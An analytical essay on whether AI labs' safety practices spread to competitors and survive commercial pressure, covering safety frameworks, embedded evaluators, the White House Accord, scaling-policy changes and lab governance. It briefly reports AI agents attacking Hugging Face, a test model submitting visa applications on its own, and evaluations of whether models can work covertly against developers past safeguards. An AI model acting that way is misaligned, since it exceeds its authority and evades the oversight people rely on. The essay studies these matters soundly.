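Under Gan's numbers, a lab with strong enough values should slow down even if no other lab does. A lab that refuses could reasonably object that the numbers are invented, or that its rivals are more dangerous than it is, a possibility the model excludes. If the rivals are much more dangerous, slowing down can raise the total risk, as it does when the team with a large lead slows down in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

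A lab's concern for safety also has to lead to a commitment that rivals can rely on. A leader in that race who cares about safety but makes no commitment behaves exactly like one who doesn't care. In Gan's model, a voluntary promise by all three labs to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

A lab might also make its models safer without slowing down. Race models mostly leave out this option because they treat safety as something a lab gains by giving up speed. Suppose one of Gan's three labs removed all the danger from its own models and still put 50% of its computing power into research. The chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 60%, nearly as far as if the lab had almost stopped its research. The lab would keep its chance of winning the prize, and its rivals would have no reason to change their speed. No lab can make its models perfectly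 safe, and some precautions take time. But where a lab can reduce the danger without losing much speed, its values can matter a good deal even if no rival responds to them.

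## Whether rivals and lawmakers adopt one lab's safety practices

A careful lab would do much more good if its competitors copied it. Amodei says they do, and the public record since 2023 allows a rough check. Two labs can adopt the same practice within weeks without one copying the other, because the same accident alarmed both, a government made the same request to both, or people who changed employers brought the idea with them. If one lab's example caused another's decision, the second lab should act later than the first, borrow details it had no other reason to choose, and act without a deadline from somebody else. It should also adopt the demanding parts of the practice, since a title is easy to copy.

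### Frontier safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Five weeks later OpenAI announced a similar policy and explained that it had avoided the word "scaling" because a model can become much more capable without becoming much bigger. OpenAI was therefore aware of the existing idea when it wrote its policy. It published the policy, called the Preparedness Framework, on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its version on 17 May 2024.

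Governments were also pressing companies to publish safety policies. OpenAI wrote its announcement for the British government, which had asked the leading companies to set out theirs before its summit at Bletchley Park that November. At a second summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before a third summit in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that February, and xAI published a draft. Anthropic's example had been available to all four for well over a year, but they published when the deadline arrived.

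Anthropic may still deserve some of the credit for what the governments asked for. The companies in Seoul promised to define intolerable risks, explain how they would stay below them, and not build or release a model if they couldn't. Anthropic's policy already did much the same. But METR, then called ARC Evals, had been working out what such a policy should contain and had advised Anthropic on it. Most likely, a small non-profit developed the idea, Anthropic showed that a company could operate under it, and governments got the slower companies to sign up.

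The slower companies also copied less of it. Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but left out loss of control. xAI's draft applied only to future models not yet in development, and the company missed its deadline for a final version by three months.

The best sign that safety practices spread in substance came in 2025, when three companies added safeguards that cost money and annoy some customers. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help somebody make a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent, and Google added protections to a Gemini model in August. The three companies' models were improving at about the same rate, which explains the timing but not why all three had already written down a point at which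 they would act.

xAI offers a rough comparison. It released Grok 4 that July without a safety report, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. In August xAI published a report that described filters for dangerous biology and chemistry questions. This is closer to Amodei's account than the February deadline is, although embarrassment seems to have done the work, and not recruits or customers.

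By then lawmakers were also adopting the framework. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, commits developers of the most capable models to write one and keep to it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework. In about two years, a practice that one company adopted voluntarily had become a legal duty for its competitors, though several companies loosened their own frameworks during that time.

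### The weekend of 12 September 2026

Embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access to a lab's models and processes, caught on much faster, at least as a promise. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in an essay on the morning of Saturday 12 September. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), three rivals replied the same day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now runs xAI, wrote an hour after the essay that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at half past twelve that the frontier needed pacing. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote at seven in the evening that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

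The order of events is consistent with imitation, and Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. But the companies also faced the same pressure that week. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic three days earlier, members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House not to send them home, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI, and the midterm elections were 51 days away. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

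The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was another common cause. Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Anyone who accepted this argument had a reason to want evaluators inside the company, whether or not Anthropic had brought them in first.

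Under this pressure the labs would probably have made some statement about safety that month without Amodei, but his essay better explains what Altman promised. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and he used Amodei's standard of "employee-like access". He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. The replies Berkowitz quoted from Musk and Hassabis contained no such commitment. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know it had all been a bid to capture the regulators.

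### The White House Accord

Seventeen days later, on 29 September, the idea spread from two companies to six when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the companies' leaders had drafted the principles themselves.

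Under the Accord, more companies committed to a weaker version of Anthropic's idea. Meta and Nvidia, which had not been among the four companies that endorsed Amodei's essay that Saturday, both promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That promise does not require employee-like access, and a company could probably satisfy it by hiring a firm to review its paperwork.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the six companies agreed on in early December. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no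 deadline for finishing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have had safety teams for years, so the pledge to form one changes little for them. It may change more at companies with less developed safety operations, where a common minimum helps most.

A careful lab's accidents can also affect its rivals' obligations. A model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, and the incident prompted the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, the government task force that oversees the Accord, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. By mid-October the task force was telling labs to report such behaviour, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

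### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic let outside evaluators in before OpenAI did. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI announced its own scheme with four outside organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
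|---|---|---|
| Promise | 12 September | 12 September |
| Announced start | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | METR, with six staff on site; SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Duration | Ongoing, by Amodei's promise | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Models, training data and other records chosen for each assessment |
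| Publication | Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the staffing and equipment at Anthropic, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the four-month figure.

Critics said OpenAI's scheme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This restriction matters a good deal for judging safety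 culture, because evaluators can read test results in a file but are more likely to learn from a worried engineer that somebody explained a result away.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, called Altman's pledge an overpromise that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, but he had also been its technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

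Still, parts of the scheme are substantial. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will test whether models could work covertly against their developers without the safeguards noticing. OpenAI can't redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much more like contracting, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

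Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented the scheme as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI may have been responding to pressure from the White House, or it may have been imitating Anthropic, with the Accord giving it a lower standard to meet. The two influences are hard to separate because Anthropic's commitment came before the Accord and may have influenced it. OpenAI did more than the Accord seems to require and less than Anthropic promised, which is roughly what one would expect if both influences were real.

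Both companies had earlier work to build on. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers had already given METR their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they monitored them. METR therefore contributed to both of the practices that Anthropic is best known for spreading. It has spent years telling several labs what to do, and Anthropic often contributed by agreeing first and in public. Google DeepMind had been developing a different kind of outside check. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make benchmark results for private models easier to trust.

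It is still mostly unknown whether any of these schemes changes decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. Outsiders can check evaluators' access and resources more easily than their influence on decisions. The most encouraging evidence is a report METR published in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR reported that it had raised concern about recursive self-improvement and led to calls for regulation, which a company seeking only the appearance of scrutiny would have wanted to avoid.

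### OpenAI's loss figures

Good practices can also start at a lab with a worse reputation. In the second half of November, OpenAI published figures on the perplexity of its models over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and is calculated directly from the loss, the quantity that pretraining minimizes. A model with a loss of 2.0 has a perplexity of e², or about 7.4, so on average it is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely options. If the loss falls to 1.9, the perplexity falls to about 6.7.

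Labs guard their figures on how well models predict unseen text because the figures show competitors how fast pretraining is improving. For the same reason, the figures would be useful to anyone trying to enforce a limit on the pace of AI development. A lab can train a model to do well on a particular benchmark, but steady improvement at predicting ordinary, unseen text is harder to fake. The figures are comparable only if labs measure them on the same text and in the same units, since models divide text into pieces differently. They also miss gains made after pretraining, which have been large in recent years.

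Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign. No accident or deadline gives labs a separate reason to publish loss figures in particular, so a matching series from Anthropic or Google would be fairly good evidence of imitation. By the first week of December the rivals had had three weeks at most, which is too soon to expect one. They also have a reason to hesitate, because publishing better figures than OpenAI's would reveal a lead, and publishing worse ones would mean having to explain them to investors.

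OpenAI had earlier helped to set the opposite example. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, training data and the computing power used, citing competition as well as safety. Other leading labs also became more secretive around that time. Each had its own commercial reasons, so this may not have been imitation either, but companies readily adopt practices that save them money or trouble.

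### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Two other industries tried to raise their own standards after disasters, with sharply different results. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practice that began in Canada and became a condition of membership in the main American trade association in 1988.

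In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether joining Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental programme, made companies reduce their toxic emissions faster. American factories have to report these emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, allowing for differences in size and line of business. They found no evidence that membership sped up improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members. They blamed the lack of penalties, which let companies join for the reputation and ignore the code. Using a different method, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

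Comparisons like these would miss any good practice that spread from members to nonmembers, but that spread could not explain why members did worse.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the year was out, American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced people, many of them from other companies' plants, to inspect and grade every reactor. Chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting. The average American reactor shut down automatically and unexpectedly about seven times in 1980, and fewer than two times a year by the early 1990s. That improvement was large, but it is hard to tell how much of it was due to INPO. The federal regulator was also tightening its rules, and every utility with a reactor joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members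 as King and Lenox did.

INPO had support that Responsible Care lacked. The regulator could close a plant, and in 1987 it closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been asleep in the control room. INPO had warned the plant's owner for years, and after the shutdown INPO's president sent the owner's board a harsh assessment. The company's chief executive soon left. The industry's insurer also charged less for plants with good grades. Most utilities were regional monopolies at the time, so they could help each other fix problems without losing customers. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the utilities believed that another accident anywhere might ruin them all.

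AI labs seem to be acquiring some of that belief, and Amodei's advice to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to every company is almost exactly INPO's attitude. In other ways the Accord looks more like Responsible Care. It came out of a public scare, the companies drafted the principles themselves, and it sets no penalty for ignoring them. The auditors are an improvement, since the American chemical association did not require independent certification until the middle of the 2000s. But the labs compete for the same customers and staff, so frank inspection by a rival's engineers is hard to imagine. Evaluators from organisations such as METR avoid that problem, but they have no power to close a data centre.

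### Influence on the law, in both directions

Only legislation could create a regulator with real powers, and Anthropic has tried to influence legislation too. It endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it, and pointed out that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other labs already did. Existing practice helps lawmakers because opponents find it hard to call a requirement unworkable when several companies already meet it. It also limits what the law adds at first, because the law keeps compliant companies from going back and makes the others catch up without raising the standard of the best labs.

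One lab's support does not guarantee that a bill becomes law. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, a more demanding California bill, and then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and the bill that succeeded, which required less and met less resistance. Anthropic's endorsement probably helped the second bill, but Wiener had already learned a good deal from the veto about what Newsom would sign.

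In October 2026 Anthropic seemed to be pushing lawmakers toward weaker safety rules. Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that the company had been circulating, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that evaluators would not have needed a licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

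A weak proposal from a company known for safety can do more damage than the same proposal from anyone else, because a legislator may take it as the most that a reasonable person would ask for. Six weeks later, Amodei published five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. He wrote, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. He had also opposed an attempt in 2025 to block state AI laws without passing a federal one. The principles are considerably stronger than the leaked draft. Either criticism changed Anthropic's position or the draft never reflected its views very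 well, and in both cases the company's lobbying improved once other people could read it.

### The risk of agreeing

Competitors that copy one another's safety practices may have to defend themselves in court. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

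Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. It does not forbid a company from deciding on its own to copy a rival, and the Supreme Court has held that parallel behaviour alone does not prove a conspiracy. But companies' public statements can look like an offer and an acceptance. Felstead uses OpenAI's charter to show where the line between independent action and agreement might fall. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-minded project that gets close to AGI first and to start helping it. OpenAI could stop competing by its own decision, but the other project would have to accept the help, which begins to look like an agreement.

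The antitrust risk also varies with the practice. Giving evaluators access doesn't restrict any lab's output, and a court would probably weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. A joint pause is harder to defend because a court could treat it as an agreement among competitors to produce less, a clear example of what the statute was meant to stop. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore greatest for slowing down, which is also the step a lab is least likely to copy without an assurance that others will do the same.

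Felstead proposes that Congress extend a law protecting joint research to cover pauses tied to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review. Felstead also proposes extending the exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats. A faster remedy in the proposal is for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to restore the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, with explicit protection for safety work. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented from the withdrawal as a member of the commission, now chairs it and is the official best placed to issue new guidance. He already works with the labs that need it, as a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Until the agencies issue new guidance, a lab's safest way to follow a rival's slowdown is to do so without discussing it, though the rival may not notice.

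## Whether a lab's safety commitments survive competitors and investors

A safety practice that spreads from lab to lab still has to last once following it puts a lab at a disadvantage. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each given up at least one public commitment since 2023. Anthropic has also refused a demand from the Pentagon and delayed training a model, though both decisions hurt it somewhat. These cases are too few for statistics, but they are worth comparing because they differ in how much the lab stood to lose, how public the decision was, and what competitors were doing.

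### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. When it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, the non-profit's board kept control and owed investors no duty to maximise their returns. OpenAI warned investors in the operating agreement that they would be wise to treat their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Many had money at stake because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days,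 and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

It is doubtful how much safety had to do with the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a former director, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The episode is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI abandoned a safety commitment, but much better evidence about the structure that was supposed to protect such commitments. The directors had all the legal power they needed, but OpenAI's value lay mostly in its staff and in Microsoft's money and computers, and both could go elsewhere within days. The directors also did not give a specific public reason for the firing,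 and they might have kept more of the staff's support if they had.

A clearer case of a broken promise began that July, when OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

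OpenAI could miss this target without anybody outside noticing, because it published neither a schedule nor figures. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised share of its computing power would have shrunk as the total grew. If the company had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 500 two years later, the promised 20 units would have fallen from 20% of the total to 4%.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

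OpenAI changed a more formal commitment in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework required safeguards for any model that reached a dangerous level of capability, and a new provision made that requirement depend on what rivals did. The company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "If another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards ..." Fortune (2025) reported that the sentence drew criticism.

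The framework's conditions are fairly strict. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed such a system. It can then lower its safeguards in that area only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the rival, with evidence to show it. But OpenAI makes each of these judgements itself. The framework also has its internal Safety Advisory Group consider the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

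Other labs had similar provisions. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces how Anthropic's grew from a narrow exception in 2023 to a broad one in 2024. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that some of its safeguards would do little good unless the whole industry adopted them, and that its own adoption might depend on others. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a model is critically dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an equally capable model from a competitor could take Meta's out of that category.

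| Policy | What brings the clause into play | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes, or will soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, and would press the US government to act |
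| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Google DeepMind may not adopt some of its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on the conditions above |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its serious rivals can show that they are careful | Anthropic must delay until it can make a strong safety case or match its rivals |

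Such clauses are reasonable for deliberate misuse, since criminals will turn to the least guarded model anyway, but not for loss of control, where one lab's good containment stays useful whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's clause still covers every category of danger the company tracks, including AI that improves itself. Only the company's own judgement about overall risk would stop it from applying the clause to self-improving AI.

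Clauses like these can also lead several labs to weaken their safeguards. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, and three labs with a clause like OpenAI's score 90, 80 and 70. If a fourth lab releases an equally capable model with safeguards at 20, each of the three may drop to 21 and truthfully say that its own change adds little risk, given what is already on the market. OpenAI's clause does not require the company to restore its safeguards if the fourth lab later improves.

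### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic described its original Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would stop if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the commitment.

Anthropic's main reason was close to the swamping argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough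 to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights is now among the recommendations.

Williams and Freund report a second reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. There are signs that this pressure was real. Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the threshold for fully automating the work of a junior researcher, but that ruling this out was getting harder and needed more subjective judgement than the company liked. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. The timing is consistent with Anthropic fixing a rule that was distorting its judgement, and also with it dropping a rule that was about to constrain it.

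Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a roadmap of explicitly non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the earlier clause had already made the promise conditional, so they think it better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't carry out. But they think a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and might have moved others to act. They don't expect a report that admits to unacceptable risk while justifying a release to have that effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the reports.

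Their defence works for the decision in February 2026, but less well for the two and a half years before it. They acknowledge that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it. The company gained trust from that impression, and anyone deciding how much to rely on its current commitments should take this into account.

The new policy also shifts the burden of proof. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if it found that a rival was careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and must tighten them only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or that it has a clear lead. Suppose it faces ten decisions about holding back a model while it has no clear lead. In two it has strong evidence that every rival is careful, in three it has strong evidence that one is reckless, and in five it can't tell. The old policy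 would have had it hold back in seven of the ten, while the new one requires it in two. Anthropic expects unclear cases to be common, writing that it will often lack the information to know whether one of its scenarios applies.

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in place, including the protections against biological and chemical weapons that it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. But on 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic had slightly narrowed those protections by changing its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people getting round the model's filters, not from a stolen copy. The explanation is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had given it some months earlier.

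### A rule that lasted twelve weeks

Customers can weaken a safeguard as much as competitors can. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, from 9 June 2026 the company kept everything that users sent to its most capable models, and everything the models produced, for 30 days. This mainly affected businesses that previously had agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing. Anthropic made the change for safety, because when somebody steals a company's login and uses Claude for a cyberattack, the abuse is hard to detect without monitoring the traffic for abnormal behaviour.

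Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a supplier hold their confidential records. On 1 September, twelve weeks after the rule began, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). It had worked with more than 100 customers on a system that stores the data on cloud servers the customer controls, and eligible customers could go back to having nothing stored until that system was ready. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* on 23 November that business customers could now keep the records on their own servers.

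Zarkesh counts this among the safety policies that gave way to competition, which is about half right. When the plan leaked in August, Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, pointed out that a compulsory copy would still exist and only its location would change. If the new system detects misuse as well as the old one did, Anthropic will have kept the safeguard and removed most of the objection to it. But for nearly twelve weeks, some of its largest customers could use models that Anthropic considered dangerous enough to need monitoring, without the records it had said monitoring required. Anthropic could have kept the rule in force until the replacement was ready, but chose not to.

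### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it kept insisting on assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept such restrictions. On 27 February, three days after the new scaling policy took effect, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors.

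The company held to its position and went to court. A federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one on 25 September, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Amodei included the clash in the list of costly choices that Mowshowitz reprinted.

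After employees protested against a Pentagon contract in 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025, and Demis Hassabis and a colleague attributed the change partly to global competition for leadership in AI.

Anthropic's refusal may not have changed much about what the Pentagon can do, because OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the night of Trump's order. OpenAI said the agreement included principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force, so Anthropic may have influenced the terms on which its rival took over. People disagree about whether those terms restrict the military more than existing law does.

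### The delay of November 2026

Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run eleven days after the company's shares began trading. New shareholders had just paid $81 billion for the shares, according to Ortutay's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

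Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Amodei isn't satisfied with progress on security and alignment by January. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and limited the internal use of one model until it had done more testing. Smaller research runs continue, and Amodei expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

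Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in capabilities research is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require. It may barely affect the company, especially since researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

Nine months after withdrawing its commitment to stop alone, Anthropic chose to do so partly and for a limited time. No earlier promise required this. Under the February policy, Anthropic has to delay if it is about to build a model that could double the pace of AI progress and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It had said in the autumn that it met its threshold for AI that speeds up research that much, but other American labs were at most a few months behind, so it could hardly claim a clear lead. A sentence it added in April made clear that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.

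### What the share price can tell

Investors did not appear to mind. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading can't establish that shareholders reward caution, though it would help the race to the top if they did.

A 7% rise was not unusual for this stock. The shares closed 17% above their offer price on the first day, and Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) that they fell below it within a week. By 4 December they stood about 45% above it. Nolan also mentions rumours over the preceding weekend, unconfirmed by Anthropic, that the company had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Some buyers may have been reacting to those rumours, or have read the delay as a hint that the next model would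 be unusually powerful.

The direct cost of a six-week delay is also too small to see in the stock price. If every future profit arrived six weeks late and investors discounted the future at 10% a year, the company would be worth about 1% less, and its stock moves by several per cent on an ordinary day. Losing customers or a technical lead to a rival would cost much more, but investors would learn about that over months. Their reaction shows at most that they didn't panic over a short delay, and is very weak evidence of how they would react to a long one.

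### Who can overrule a cautious lab

Anthropic has arranged for shareholders to have almost no say in such decisions. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) describes the arrangement, based on the company's share-sale filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On nearly all other matters, a single share held by the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. They lose it only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

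This protects the founders from outsiders who want the company to go faster. It gives much less protection if the founders themselves want to go faster, because then only the trust could stop them, by choosing different directors. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust has a limited formal role in safety policy. The board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy "in consultation with" the trust, so the trustees had no veto over the removal of the pause commitment. Since April, they have been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and they must approve the reviewers.

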